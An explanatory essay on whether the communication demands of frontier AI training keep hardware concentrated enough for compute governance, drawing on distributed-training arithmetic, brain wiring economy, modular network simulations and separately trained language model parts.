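# Will communication limits keep frontier AI training concentrated enough to govern?

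## What training has to communicate, and why oversight relies on concentrated hardware

Compute governance is the oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) through the chips and computing power it needs. Governments already practise it when they restrict exports of AI chips or ask developers to report very large training runs. Much of it depends on where the hardware is. Developers have trained the leading AI models, called frontier models, in a few very large data centres, which are hard to hide because they use as much electricity as a town. Developers put the chips together partly because thousands of chips training a single model have to exchange enormous amounts of data every few seconds, and only short, fast, expensive links have carried that traffic in time. If developers could train a frontier model over slow links between many sites, some kinds of oversight would stop working.

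### One training step

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, that determine how it turns text into a prediction of what comes next. Training starts with parameters that predict badly and repeatedly corrects them. *The Ultra-Scale Playbook*, a guide to large training runs from the AI company Hugging Face, divides each correction into three operations. In the forward pass, the chips run a batch of text through the model to get its predictions. In the backward pass, they use the errors in those predictions to calculate the gradient, a list of small changes with one entry per parameter. An optimiser then uses the gradient to adjust the parameters slightly before the next batch.

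The *Playbook* puts a typical recent batch at 4 million to 60 million tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A run consists of a great many such steps, and they have to happen in order because each one starts from the parameters that the last one left. Adding chips can shorten a step, but it can't make the steps run in parallel.

A single chip has too little memory to train a frontier model and would take too long. According to the *Playbook*, a model with 70 billion parameters needs about 1,120 gigabytes for its parameters, gradients and optimiser records, while an Nvidia H100, a standard AI chip, holds 80 gigabytes. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) that the main training phase of its V3 model took 2.664 million chip-hours, or about 300 years on one chip. Developers therefore split the work across thousands of chips, and how they split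 it determines what data must cross the links between them.

Under data parallelism, each group of chips holds a full copy of the model, called a replica, and processes its own share of the batch. *How to Parallelize a Transformer for Training*, a chapter of the online textbook How To Scale Your Model, explains that the forward pass needs no communication between replicas. After the backward pass, each replica has a gradient that reflects only its own share of the batch, so the replicas combine their gradients and all apply the same result. This exchange is called synchronisation, and in the standard method it happens at every training step.

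The size of that message depends on the number of parameters. It does not depend on how much text a replica has just read. If a developer doubles the number of replicas and keeps the batch the same, each replica has half as much computing to do and exactly as much to send. Past some point the chips spend their time waiting. The chapter gives the condition for staying clear of that point as

B / X > C / W

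where B is the number of tokens in the batch, X the number of chips, C the operations a chip performs per second, and W the bytes per second that its links carry. For one of Google's AI chips, the TPU v5p, the right-hand side comes to about 2,550 tokens per chip along one line of links. Developers clear that bar fairly easily inside a data centre.

Pipeline parallelism splits the model instead of the data. A language model is a stack of layers (V3 has 61), and each machine holds a few neighbouring ones, so none needs room for the whole model. Each machine sends its intermediate results to the machine with the next layers, and in the backward pass the corrections travel back the same way. *How To Scale Your Model* describes this traffic as minimal, a single hop from one stage to the next. The drawback is idle time, since later stages must wait for results from earlier ones. *Insights into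 DeepSeek-V3* (2025), DeepSeek's account of the hardware behind the model, reports about 2 seconds of idle time in a step of about 20 seconds.

Large runs mix these schemes and add others. DeepSeek trained its V3 model with 16 pipeline stages and data parallelism, and also divided individual layers across machines. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token, because each layer contains many specialised blocks called experts and sends each token to only a few of them. The experts sit on different machines, so tokens cross the network inside almost every layer. DeepSeek found this traffic heavy enough that it redesigned the model to limit it, allowing each token to be sent to at most four machines per layer.

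### Bandwidth and latency

A link's bandwidth and latency both matter here. Bandwidth is how much data the link carries per second. Latency is how long a signal takes to cross it, however little data the signal carries. A lorry full of hard drives has very high bandwidth but also very high latency.

Each eight-chip machine in DeepSeek's cluster had eight network cards, each with a bandwidth of 400 gigabits per second (Gbps). Chips within a machine had even faster links. Latency between machines was about 3 to 4 millionths of a second. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computing power behind AI, uses 60 megabits per second (Mbps) as a typical home upload speed in *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025). One of DeepSeek's network cards had more than 6,000 times that bandwidth.

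Latency differs by a comparable factor and is harder to improve by spending more. Light travels through glass fibre at roughly 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a signal between cities 1,000 kilometres apart takes about 5 milliseconds, over a thousand times as long as a signal inside the cluster. This hardly matters for gradients, which are sent as one very long message whose transfer time depends mostly on bandwidth. It matters more for pipeline and expert traffic, which consists of many shorter messages, each of which can delay the next piece of work.

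Slow links lower compute utilisation, the share of time that chips spend computing rather than waiting for data. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) illustrates this with round numbers. If a batch takes 4 seconds to process and synchronisation takes 1 more, utilisation is 80%. Over the public internet, synchronisation might take 60 seconds. Utilisation then falls to 4 seconds in 64, or 6.25%, and the developer needs sixteen times as many chip-hours as it would if the chips never waited.

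### The 5,000-year example

Epoch AI worked out what would happen if someone trained a model like V3 by plain data parallelism over home connections. Each participant would hold a full replica and synchronise after every batch. With 32 bits for each entry in the gradient, and a factor of two because each replica has to send its changes out and get the combined result back, one update takes

2 × 671 billion × 32 bits ÷ 60 million bits per second ≈ 8 days.

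DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens in batches of about 63 million, or about 235,000 updates. If each update took 8 days, the run would last about 5,000 years.

DeepSeek trained its model in less than two months on 2,048 chips in one cluster, taking about 20 seconds per update. In the 8 days that one update would take over a home connection, the cluster completed about 35,000. Its chips had fast network cards, and each chip held only a slice of the model, so it had to send only that slice's gradients.

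The inequality from How To Scale Your Model supports the same conclusion, and it doesn't depend on the model's size. If a 60 Mbps upload replaced the TPU's own links, each chip would have to process about 60 million tokens per step for computation to take longer than communication. That is nearly all of DeepSeek's batch, so the batch would have enough tokens for only one chip.

Still, the 5,000-year figure applies to one method under one rather odd set of assumptions. At the *Playbook*'s 16 bytes per parameter, a full replica of a 671-billion-parameter model fills nearly 11 terabytes of memory, or more than 130 H100s, and nobody with that much hardware would connect it through a household line. At 10 Gbps, which a small data centre might well have, the same calculation gives about 72 minutes per update and 32 years for the run. That is still far too slow, but by a factor of about 200 rather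 than more than 30,000. The rest of the gap comes from synchronising at every batch and sending every entry at full precision, and researchers have since developed methods that avoid both. The example is best read as a measure of the problem those methods have to solve.

Smaller models are easier to synchronise, even without them. Epoch AI calculates that participants could synchronise a model of about 600 million parameters, less than a thousandth the size of DeepSeek-V3, in under ten minutes over a 60 Mbps line.

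### Multi-site training and internet training

A developer can train a model across more than one building in two ways. In multi-site training, one organisation trains one model in several data centres joined by dedicated links. In internet training, machines that usually belong to many different owners train one model together over ordinary internet connections.

The literature has no settled names for these two kinds of training. Kryś and colleagues call the first "distributed" and the second "decentralised", and they fairly complain that policy discussions conflate the two. Engineers have long used "distributed training" for any run on more than one chip, which now covers every large model. Epoch AI uses "decentralized" for both linked company data centres and pooled home computers, and distinguishes them by adding "over the internet". Readers of policy papers therefore have to check which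 kind of training either word refers to.

Kryś and colleagues classify training runs by how many parties supply the computing power and how many sites it is spread across. They give xAI's Grok 3 as an example of one party using one site. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 involved one party and several sites, while INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model that the startup Prime Intellect trained over the internet, involved many parties and many sites. Their definition of decentralised training also requires that no central body coordinates the run. That condition seems too strict to be very useful yet, because they acknowledge that no training protocol has fully met it. The type of link and the number of owners are easier to establish, and an overseer would want to know both.

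The motives differ as well. Companies spread training across several sites mainly to get enough electricity. Kryś and colleagues put the largest runs of 2025 well above 100 megawatts and cite projections of 5 gigawatts or more by 2030. It is easier to find ten sites with one gigawatt each than one site with ten, and these companies can pay for private fibre between their buildings. People who pool hardware over the internet mostly want models that nobody owns alone, trained on existing machines.

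Training across several large data centres and training over the internet have very different consequences for oversight. A run split across five connected data centres still uses enormous facilities, and Epoch AI judges that governments could track it about as easily as a run in one. Epoch AI is worried about internet training, because many proposals for monitoring and regulating AI depend on it staying far behind the frontier.

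### The argument for governing AI through its hardware

The case for compute governance has several strands, and the one that depends on communication runs in four steps:

1. Training a frontier model requires very fast links between chips.
2. Fast links are practical mainly over short distances, so the chips sit together in large data centres.
3. Hardware gathered in this way is visible, countable and in the hands of few owners.
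4. Governments can therefore attach rules to it.

Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, made the fullest early case for the approach. They do not lay the argument out as a chain, but all of its parts are there. Developers typically concentrate their clusters in large data centres, they write, to avoid the inefficiencies of communication. The resulting facilities held tens of thousands of chips in early 2024, drew up to dozens of megawatts, covered the area of several football fields and cost as much as several billion dollars. Their builders had to go through permits and negotiations over power supply. Heim, Anderljung and colleagues, in *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, a summary by four of the authors, put the point in a phrase: the chips that advanced training needs "cannot be acquired or used inconspicuously".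 (They also mention that several of the paper's nineteen authors worked at OpenAI, and call suspicion on that account healthy.)

The paper then describes how governments could use such hardware to see who is developing what, steer computing power towards some uses and away from others, and enforce rules by withholding it. Some rules have explicitly targeted concentrated hardware, such as the American reporting requirement of 2023, since revoked, for clusters above a set size in a single data centre.

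Sastry and colleagues acknowledged weak points in compute governance. A government that has found a data centre does not yet know what is running inside it, and some sites might be underground or inside other industrial plants. They also noted that hardware would become harder to detect if developers learned to split training over many data centres or to use lesser chips, and that compute governance works better when large amounts of computing require a large building. In February 2024, they considered training on masses of scattered gaming chips technically infeasible, though they saw no fundamental reason why it had to stay that way. Before the end of that year, Prime Intellect had trained its 10-billion-parameter model on machines on different continents. The model was far from the frontier, but it showed that training across distant sites was feasible.

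One of the four steps can fail without the others failing, though. If scattered hardware could train a frontier model, the second step would fail, but the third could still hold, at least in part, because AI chips are scarce and expensive wherever they are. Sastry and colleagues name four properties that make computing power governable: it is detectable, governments can exclude people from it, they can measure it, and very few companies can produce it. Only detectability depends heavily on the hardware being in one place. The large majority of the most advanced AI chips come from one manufacturer, TSMC in Taiwan, which depends on machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. Officials can count chips as they leave the factory without satellite images of the buildings where they end up.

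Kryś and colleagues stress that methods that reduce communication change how developers can use computing power but not how much they need, so they expect export controls to stay relevant. Such controls shaped DeepSeek's cluster. According to *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*, the cluster used H800s, a variant of the H100 whose links inside each machine the manufacturer had slowed from 900 to 400 gigabytes per second to comply with regulations. DeepSeek had designed a network for up to 16,384 chips but installed just over 2,000, which it also attributed to policy and regulatory constraints. These limits took effect without anyone having to find the data centre, but DeepSeek still trained a model that it rated as comparable to the leading closed ones. Controls that successfully restrict hardware may therefore still fail to achieve their aim.

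Dispersing training affects each part of "visible, countable and owned by few" differently. Multi-site training leaves all three largely unchanged. Internet training reduces visibility first, since a rack of chips in an ordinary office park needs no special permit or new power line. Ownership may or may not spread, depending on whether the participants are thousands of strangers or a handful of firms with spare capacity. The chips remain countable as long as somebody keeps records after the first sale. Counting is least reliable for gaming chips, the kind a volunteer would have at home. The export controls that Sastry and colleagues describe largely exempted these chips.

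## Brain anatomy: what long connections cost

Connecting nerve cells over long distances, like connecting chips, takes a lot of resources. The human neocortex, the folded outer sheet of the brain, has about 10 billion nerve cells, and a direct link between two distant ones needs a fibre that runs the whole way. Brains of every size have few such links for the number of cells they contain. Their anatomy is some evidence of how few long connections a large network can work with, and of what it loses by having so few.

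The idea that nervous systems save on wiring, which neuroscientists now call wiring economy, goes back to the Spanish anatomist Santiago Ramón y Cajal. *Communication in Neuronal Networks* (Laughlin and Sejnowski, 2003) quotes his conclusion that the varied shapes of nerve cells, or neurons, follow laws that conserve time, space and material. In its strong form, the claim is that evolution has minimized the total resources that connections use. The weaker form, which has held up better, is that connections use few resources but could use fewer.

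The best evidence for the strong form comes from the worm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, which has 302 neurons in 11 clusters. An exhaustive search of other ways to place the clusters found none with shorter wiring. Nobody could run that search on a human brain, but its connections are also overwhelmingly local. Laughlin and Sejnowski put the chance of a direct connection at about one in a hundred for two neurons in the same millimetre-wide column of cortex, and about one in a million for distant neurons.

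### Volume, energy and delay

A neuron sends signals along a fibre called an axon and receives them on branches called dendrites. Grey matter contains the cell bodies, the short-range wiring and the synapses, the junctions where signals pass from cell to cell. White matter consists of the long axons. In a large brain, most of these have a fatty coating called myelin, which speeds up signals.

Wiring takes up much of the cortex. White matter fills 44% of the human cortex, according to Laughlin and Sejnowski, and axons and dendrites make up about 60% of the grey matter. One cubic millimetre of mouse cortex contains 4 kilometres of axon.

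Long connections also use energy. The brain uses about 20% of an adult's resting energy and 60% of an infant's. Sending impulses along axons takes more than a third of the energy supplied to the cortical grey matter. The human cortex's energy supply is estimated to support less than one impulse per neuron per second. The long axons could in principle carry about a terabit per second in total (10 billion axons at 100 bits per second each), but the brain has nowhere near enough energy to use that capacity.

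Much of the energy goes to local wiring, so this is a weaker argument against long fibres than it looks. *Making BREAD*, an article on what AI might borrow from biology, points out that white matter makes up about half of the human brain but uses less energy than grey matter, because its axons have few ion channels, the pores through which electric charge crosses the cell membrane. Most of the brain's energy also seems to go to keeping the network running, whether or not it is working on a task. Quanta Magazine's *How Much Energy Does It Take to Think* (2025) describes an analysis by Jamadar's laboratory, based on glucose use and blood flow, in which a brain working on a task used only 5% more energy than a resting one.

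The third cost is delay. Wen and Chklovskii (2005), in *Segregation of the Brain into Gray and White Matter*, assume that a signal in a myelinated axon travels at about 5 metres per second for each micrometre of the axon's diameter. At that speed, a signal in an axon one micrometre thick takes 20 milliseconds to travel 10 centimetres. Doubling the diameter halves the delay but quadruples the axon's volume. Shortening the delay takes even more volume in fibres without myelin, because their speed rises only with about the square root of their diameter. Halving the delay requires a fibre about four times as thick, with about sixteen times the volume.

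### White matter in small and large brains

In 2000 Zhang and Sejnowski compared the cortexes of 59 mammal species, which ranged in volume over five to six orders of magnitude. When white matter volume is plotted against grey matter volume on logarithmic scales, the species fall almost exactly on a line with a slope of 1.23, a result that Laughlin and Sejnowski reproduce. A mammal with ten times as much grey matter as another therefore has about 17 times as much white matter.

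A short calculation gives nearly the same number. If each square millimetre of cortex sends out a fixed number of long fibres of fixed thickness, the number of fibres grows with the area of the cortex, and their length grows with the width of the brain. Cortex gets slightly thicker in larger brains, so its area grows as the 0.90 power of grey matter volume, while width grows as the 0.33 power. The product of the two therefore grows as the 1.23 power. But Bassett, Greenfield and colleagues (2010), in *Efficient Physical Embedding of Topologically Complex Information Processing Networks*, warn that the model also assumes a constant number of neurons under each unit of surface, which later counts have made look unrealistic.

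Other samples give somewhat lower slopes. *Frontal White Matter Volume Is Associated with Brain Enlargement* reports 1.18 for 18 anthropoid primates, the group that includes monkeys and apes. *Relation of connectome topology to brain volume across 103 mammalian species* (Puxeddu, Faskowitz and colleagues, 2024) reports 1.16 from scans of 201 animals. White matter grows faster than grey matter in all these samples.

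Ardesch, Scholtens and colleagues (2021) found in *Scaling Principles of White Matter Connectivity* that larger primate brains are less well connected. They compared brain scans from 14 species, from a galago with a cerebrum of 2.6 cubic centimetres to humans with 905, a 350-fold range. White matter rose from 37% to 48% of cerebral volume across that range, but this was not enough to keep the cortex equally well connected as its surface expanded.

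To measure the effect on the network, Ardesch and colleagues divided every cortex into 50 regions per hemisphere. They then traced fibres between the regions with diffusion MRI, which infers the direction of fibres from the movement of water along them. In the galago, 52% of the possible links between regions existed, compared with 31–37% in the great apes, including humans. Connections shorter than about a fifth of the brain's length made up 36% of the total in the galago, 41% in chimpanzees and 60% in humans. In brains with a smaller share of long links, regions formed tighter local clusters, and a signal had to pass through more regions to cross the network.

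The trend in connection lengths is loose. Brain size accounted for roughly a third of the variation between species, and for seven of the species the data came from a single animal. Fibre tracking also tends to miss long tracts, and larger brains have longer tracts, so the method could exaggerate the decline. Ardesch and colleagues checked this by measuring the corpus callosum, the thick band of fibres between the hemispheres, which is visible on an ordinary scan without tracking. The galago has one square centimetre of it for every 90 square centimetres of cortex, chimpanzees have one for every 132, and humans have one for every 211. Larger primate brains therefore probably do have relatively fewer long connections.

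It is less clear whether the same holds for mammals in general. Puxeddu and colleagues found that in larger brains, physical closeness has more effect on which regions group into modules and how efficiently regions communicate. But they mention an earlier study of the same collection of scans, which found overall connectivity and wiring cost to be much the same in all mammals. Ardesch and colleagues consider that result compatible with theirs because, in their view, brains with fewer links between the hemispheres have more links inside each one. However, the densities they report come from inside each hemisphere, and those fell too, so the two findings have yet to be properly reconciled.

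It is also unclear whether a single scaling law exists. *Different scaling of white matter volume, cortical connectivity, and gyrification* compares rodents with primates. Its exponents imply that a tenfold increase in neurons multiplies cortical volume by about 45 in rodents but only about nine in primates. White matter also scales differently with grey matter in the two groups. *White Matter Volume and White/Gray Matter Ratio in Mammalian Species* extends the comparison to several groups of mammals and again finds no universal relation, although a global principle of minimal wiring would predict one. The single line through 59 species seems to combine several groups, each with its own line.

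### Rent's rule

Engineers have a formula for how the connections of a network divide between near and far. In the 1960s Rent noticed that in computer circuits the number of wires leaving a block of components follows

E = kN^p

where N is the number of components in the block, E the number of connections that cross its boundary, k the number that a single component has, and p the Rent exponent, usually between 0 and 1. The exponent determines how quickly a block closes in on itself as it grows.

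If p = 0.75 and k = 4, one component has 4 outside connections, a block of 16 has 32 (4 × 16^0.75), and a block of 256 has 256. Each 16-fold increase in block size multiplies outside connections by only 8, so the number per component halves, from 4 to 2 to 1. In a three-dimensional grid where components connect only to their neighbours, p would be 2/3, because a block's surface grows as the 2/3 power of its volume, and a 16-fold increase in size would multiply outside connections by 6.3. In a network wired at random, regardless of distance, p approaches 1 as the network becomes very large.

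Bassett and colleagues looked for Rent's rule in the human brain, the worm's nervous system and a benchmark computer chip. They used two maps of the human brain. The first had 104 regions and came from scans of 259 people, and they counted regions as connected if their volumes varied together from person to person. The second had 1,000 regions and came from fibre tracking in five people. The worm network included 277 of its neurons, and the chip had 440 logic gates.

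Bassett and colleagues measured the exponent in two ways. First they ignored the physical layout and repeatedly split each network in half, cutting as few connections as possible. This gave exponents between 0.73 and 0.78 for all four maps, with margins of error of up to 0.07, so worm, brain and chip were indistinguishable. Then they laid thousands of boxes of random size over the physical layout and counted the connections that crossed each box's boundary. In theory this second exponent cannot be lower than the first, and equals it only if the components are laid out as economically as possible. The worm came out at 0.74 and the two brain maps at 0.78 and 0.83, all close to the minimum. The chip, whose layout they had to generate by algorithm, was the least economical at 0.90.

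Rent's rule, as measured in human brains, also roughly predicts how white matter scales with grey matter across mammal species. If long fibres have a fixed thickness, the number that can pass through the white matter depends on its cross-section, which grows as the 2/3 power of its volume. Combined with Rent's rule, this means white matter volume should grow as grey matter volume to the power 1.5p, where p is the Rent exponent. The two human maps give powers of 1.17 and 1.24, close to the 1.16 to 1.23 found in broad surveys of mammals. However, the prediction assumes that all mammals share one Rent exponent, and the differences between rodents and primates are evidence against that.

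### Why long fibres run in bundles

Wen and Chklovskii argue that the brain would be slower if long-range wiring were mixed evenly with local wiring instead of running in a separate tissue. Nothing about a long axon itself obviously requires this separation.

Their argument starts with small circuits. If every neuron in a group must be within reach of every other, the number of possible synapses grows with the square of the number of neurons. The volume grows at the same rate, so signals have further to travel. A local circuit that can tolerate a delay of about a millisecond can have about 10,000 neurons, roughly the size of a column of cortex. If all 10 billion neurons of the human neocortex were wired the same way, they would take seconds to exchange a signal.

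The alternative is a network in which each neuron has many local connections and a single long one. Wen and Chklovskii estimate the shortest possible average delay over the long connections as

T ≈ √N / B

where N is the number of neurons and B the speed of a signal per unit of axon diameter. With 10 billion neurons and 5 metres per second per micrometre, T is about 20 milliseconds. For a mouse, with 10 million neurons, it is 0.6 milliseconds. The diameter of the axons drops out of the formula. If all of them were twice as thick, signals would travel twice as fast, but the brain would swell until they had twice as far to go.

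If long axons ran through the local circuits, they would push the neurons apart and local signals would take longer. Thicker local fibres couldn't make up the lost time, because signal speed in a fibre without myelin rises more slowly than its thickness, and the extra bulk would spread the neurons out further. Long axons can make up for a detour by being thicker, because their signal speed rises in proportion to their thickness. It is therefore better for a long axon to leave the grey matter by the shortest route, join a bundle, and re-enter near its target.

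Bundles also have a drawback, because a neuron beside one has to route its connections around it to reach enough neighbours. Wen and Chklovskii show that separating long axons from local circuits works better than mixing them evenly once the long axons' combined cross-section is much larger than the square of a local circuit's width. Below that point, the best separated design and an even mixture work equally well.

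The model predicts that grey matter is about a millimetre thick, which is the right order of magnitude for a cortex of a few millimetres. It also predicts that thickness hardly changes with brain size. A thousandfold increase in brain volume should make the cortex about 2.8 times thicker, and the measured trend implies about 2.2 times. For a brain as small as the mouse's, the model favours grey matter with bundles running through it, but the mouse has a smooth sheet of cortex like larger animals.

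Wen and Chklovskii say they don't know whether delay was a crucial factor in evolution. They held the number of connections fixed and minimised delay because nobody knows how much delay an extra connection is worth. Two earlier groups had tried to derive the same anatomy by minimising volume, with inconclusive results. A better volume model might still succeed, in which case the anatomy alone would not settle whether natural selection had acted on delay or volume.

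### Brains could have cheaper wiring

Bassett and colleagues directly tested the strong form of wiring economy. They kept every component in place and the number of connections the same, then rewired each network to make its connections as short as possible. For comparison, they also rewired each network at random. The table gives the average length of a connection, measured in typical spacings between components.

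| Network | As found | Rewired at random | Rewired for shortest length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human brain, 104 regions | 3.0 | 12.0 | 1.9 |
| Human brain, 1,000 regions | 4.6 | 10.9 | 2.2 |
| Worm | 53.3 | 88.4 | 1.3 |
| Computer chip | 7.8 | 10.9 | 1.2 |

Human wiring is much shorter than random wiring, but on the finer map it is still about twice as long as it has to be. The worm's result is consistent with the search that found its layout optimal, because the two tested different changes. The search moved clusters of neurons and kept their connections, whereas Bassett and colleagues kept the neurons in place and changed the connections. The worm's clusters can be in the best places for its connections even though other connections would be far shorter.

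The networks with shorter wiring were also simpler. In the coarser human map, the Rent exponent, measured without regard to layout, fell from 0.75 to 0.59. A module 16 times larger would then have about 5 times as many outside connections rather than 8 times as many, and fewer than it would have in a grid of neighbours. Bassett and colleagues conclude that natural selection favoured more complex connections even though they required longer wiring. Their evidence that the complexity is useful comes mainly from chips, where high-performance processors have higher exponents than simple memory circuits, so its usefulness in brains is a plausible guess. *How does connectivity between cortical areas depend on brain size?* reaches a complementary conclusion from a theoretical model, that limiting brains' size and energy use probably reduces their computing power.

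More specifically, the extra wiring may provide shorter routes. A long fibre can link two regions in one step where a chain of local links would need many. In the title of a 2006 paper that Bassett and colleagues cite, Kaiser and Hilgetag attribute both non-optimal placement and short processing paths to long-distance projections.

Raj and Chen (2011), in *The Wiring Economy Principle*, found the same trade-off in people. They mapped the connections among 90 brain regions in 14 healthy volunteers with diffusion MRI. Unlike Bassett and colleagues, they gave each connection a strength, and they measured a network's total wiring as the sum of strength times distance. Almost every random network they generated with the same set of strengths needed more wiring than the real one. A program that repeatedly swapped connections, keeping only the swaps that saved wiring, found networks that needed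 less, mostly by replacing links between the hemispheres with links to structures deep inside the brain. But the average path in these networks was much longer, and many of them split into separate pieces.

So the brain's layout is near-optimal only in a qualified sense: it uses little wiring for a network that still connects every part to every other in a few steps. The network depends on its few long connections, which is a reason for caution about any design, biological or artificial, that omits them.

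### Which came first

Raj and Chen also ran the reverse experiment, keeping the connections fixed and letting the regions move. They placed the outer regions on the surface of a sphere and the deep ones on a smaller sphere inside it. Connected regions attracted each other, and all regions repelled each other so that they would not collapse into a point. The regions settled into an arrangement much like a real brain's from every random start, with the lobes in the right relative positions. When Raj and Chen rewired 5% of the connections at random before running the experiment, the resemblance disappeared. They concluded that connectivity determines anatomy.

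The experiment doesn't establish that. Neighbouring regions may be connected because they are neighbours, for instance if growing axons tend to attach to whatever is near. A program that pulls connected regions together would recover the layout in that case too. Fibre tracking makes the problem worse. It tends to miss long tracts, so the measured connection strengths already contain information about distance, which the program can use to reproduce some of the layout. Raj and Chen acknowledge the bias but doubt that it affects their finding of near-optimal wiring, because studies that ignored connection strength had similar results, and the bias should be weaker in those studies. They also assigned each region to its correct hemisphere in advance, which guaranteed some of the resemblance to the real brain.

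Comparisons between species have the same weakness. Ardesch and colleagues corrected for shared ancestry, so that closely related apes did not count as independent cases, but this kind of correction cannot show the order of events. They suggest that a shortage of fibres between the hemispheres may have led each one to specialise. The scans would look the same if the hemispheres had specialised first and then needed fewer fibres between them. Researchers cannot change the resources an axon requires in a living species and wait to see what evolves, but they can do something close to that in a simulated network.

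## Networks made of loosely linked modules: simulations and language models

In a simulation, researchers can penalize a network for its connections and see how its wiring and performance change. Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2012) did this in *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, using small networks that evolved to solve a visual puzzle. Each network received an eight-pixel image and had to determine whether the left and right halves each contained one of a set of target patterns. Over 25,000 generations, the networks that did best left the most copies, with random mutations.

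In 50 runs, selection depended only on how many of the 256 possible images a network judged correctly. In another 50, selection also favoured networks with a lower connection cost, which Clune and colleagues defined as the sum of the squared lengths of all connections. They included connection cost in selection only a quarter of the time, so that it counted less than performance.

Penalizing connections made the networks modular, meaning they had densely connected clusters with few connections between them. On a standard score, which compares the number of connections inside modules with the number expected by chance, networks scored 0.42 with the penalty and 0.18 without it. The inputs from the two halves of the image fell into separate modules in 56% of the runs with the penalty and in none of the others. Performance also improved, with the median network getting every image right with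 the penalty and 98% right without it. When the task changed to finding a pattern in either half, networks with the penalty typically adapted in 3 generations, compared with 65 for the others.

Clune and colleagues also found that networks could solve the puzzle perfectly without modules, using long, tangled wiring. The connection cost seems to have helped by steering evolution towards simpler networks, which have fewer connections to get right. The puzzle also suited modules, because a network can judge each half of the image separately. On a task that required considering all the pixels together, a connection cost still made networks more modular, but less so than on the original puzzle. A follow-up, *The evolutionary origins of hierarchy* (2015), reports that connection costs also led to modules made of smaller modules, again with better performance.

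### Training with a distance cost

Developers train language models with gradients, so evolution by random mutation is a poor stand-in. In 2023 Achterberg and colleagues added a distance cost to networks that learned from gradients. Sheeran, Ham and colleagues (2024), in *Spatial embedding promotes a specific form of modularity*, a follow-up from the same group, describe the design. They placed 100 units in a three-dimensional box, five by five by four, and let any unit connect to any other. The networks were recurrent, which means that signals circulate among the units and so preserve information over time. Training minimised

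task error + γ × Σ |W| × D × C

where W is the strength of a connection, D its length, C a measure of how easily signals pass between its two ends by all possible routes, and γ the weight of the whole penalty. Strong, long connections between units that already have many routes to each other therefore cost the most.

The networks had to remember a goal location through a delay and then pick the closer of two options. They became more modular than networks penalized only for the total strength of their connections. Achterberg's networks also developed units that responded to mixtures of task features, as many neurons do. Sheeran and colleagues report on networks that exceeded 90% accuracy, where guessing would give 25%. This shows that a network penalized for distance can still learn this task, but not how much the penalty reduces its accuracy.

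Beyh, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric constraints and cognitive inputs jointly shape emergent brain dynamics and topology*, made a more useful comparison. They gave 100 units the positions of regions in the left half of the human brain and trained them on a harder memory task. Networks without constraints reached 92% accuracy. When information could enter only through the visual regions and leave only through another set, accuracy fell to 74%. Adding a distance penalty gave 76%, which is no real difference given the variation between runs. The penalty also reduced the training that restricted networks needed from about 21,000 rounds to 12,000, though unconstrained networks needed only 4,000. The loss in accuracy therefore came from restricting where information could enter and leave, and the distance penalty did not add to it.

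Other results cast doubt on whether brain-like wiring is useful in itself. Shakiba, Rokni and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing cortical geometry, wiring, and function as inductive biases*, built networks from measurements of nearly 12,000 neurons in mouse visual cortex. Their best networks learned three decision tasks far better than simpler versions, some of which stayed near chance. Most of the gain came from starting with connection strengths derived from the neurons' recorded activity, and using the neurons' real positions added a smaller benefit. *The Computational Value of Sensory-Aligned Receptive Fields Depends on Neuronal Expressivity* (2026) tested modular wiring without any wiring cost and found no effect on performance. Modules are a good way to save on connections, but they may not help a network that doesn't need to.

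All of these networks are tiny. A hundred units with a few inputs can probably solve a simple task in many ways that need little communication between modules, but nobody has shown that a language model with hundreds of billions of parameters has the same freedom.

### Narrow channels between brain areas

The number of connections between two modules does not determine how much information passes between them. If many fibres carry closely related signals, a few numbers could replace those signals.

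Semedo and colleagues tested this in 2019 on V1 and V2, two neighbouring areas of the visual cortex with many connections between them. They recorded groups of neurons in both areas while repeatedly showing an animal the same image. The activity varied from one showing to the next, and they asked which of the variations in V1 also appeared in V2 (Simons Foundation, *Brain Areas May Use “Subspace” Communication to Talk to One Another*, 2019).

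They used reduced-rank regression. Ordinary regression predicts each V2 neuron from its own weighted sum of all the V1 neurons, whereas reduced-rank regression predicts all the V2 neurons from the same few weighted sums. If there are 100 neurons in V1 and three shared sums are enough, V1 activity can change in 97 independent directions without affecting the prediction for V2.

A few sums were enough to predict V2. They were not always the strongest patterns in V1, so the channel did not simply pass on the strongest ones. When Semedo and colleagues used one group of V1 neurons to predict another group in V1, they found no such narrow channel, which suggests the method does not produce one automatically. *Reduced rank regression for neural communication* (2025), a tutorial, reports that later studies have often found narrow channels between other pairs of regions.

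These are correlations, and they describe fluctuations in neural activity while the image stays the same, not the information the image provides. The channel may also carry different things at different times. Javadzadeh and Hofer (2022), in *Dynamic causal communication channels between neocortical areas*, tested influence directly by briefly silencing one visual area in mice while recording from another. The set of neurons that each area affected in the other changed within a tenth of a second. A channel that is narrow at any moment could still carry a lot over a longer period if what it carries changes quickly.

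In AI, the closest counterpart to a narrow channel between brain areas is the traffic between pipeline stages, where engineers can try to compress the intermediate results that one machine sends to the next. The brain's narrow channel is a reason to think such compression could work, but it isn't evidence about whether gradients can be compressed.

### Language models from separately trained parts

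Engineers have even trained parts of a language model with no communication between them and joined the parts afterwards. In *Branch-Train-Merge*, Li, Gururangan and colleagues (2022) copied a partly trained seed model and trained each copy separately on a different kind of text, such as legal or scientific writing. To answer a query, the system averages the copies' predictions, giving more weight to the copies that suit the text.

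With the same training compute, this collection predicted text better than a single standard model, but only when the copies had different subjects. It did poorly when Li and colleagues divided the text at random. The method therefore benefits from data with natural divisions, much as a modular network benefits from a puzzle with two halves.

*Branch-Train-MiX* (2024) merged the separate copies into one model. It kept each copy's feed-forward layers, which process each token on its own, as experts like those in DeepSeek-V3. It averaged the other layers, including the attention layers, which relate tokens to one another. A final round of training then adjusted the whole model. This produces a more conventional model, but the final round needs all the parts together again.

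*DiPaCo* (2024) divided a model into modules that form many possible paths from input to output. A small group of well-connected chips can train one path, and only paths that use the same module need to exchange updates for it. With paths of 150 million parameters, the system predicted text as well as a single 1.3-billion-parameter model and took 45% less time to train. The paths together make up a much larger network than any one of them, so the comparison doesn't show how well the full network would have done with joint training.

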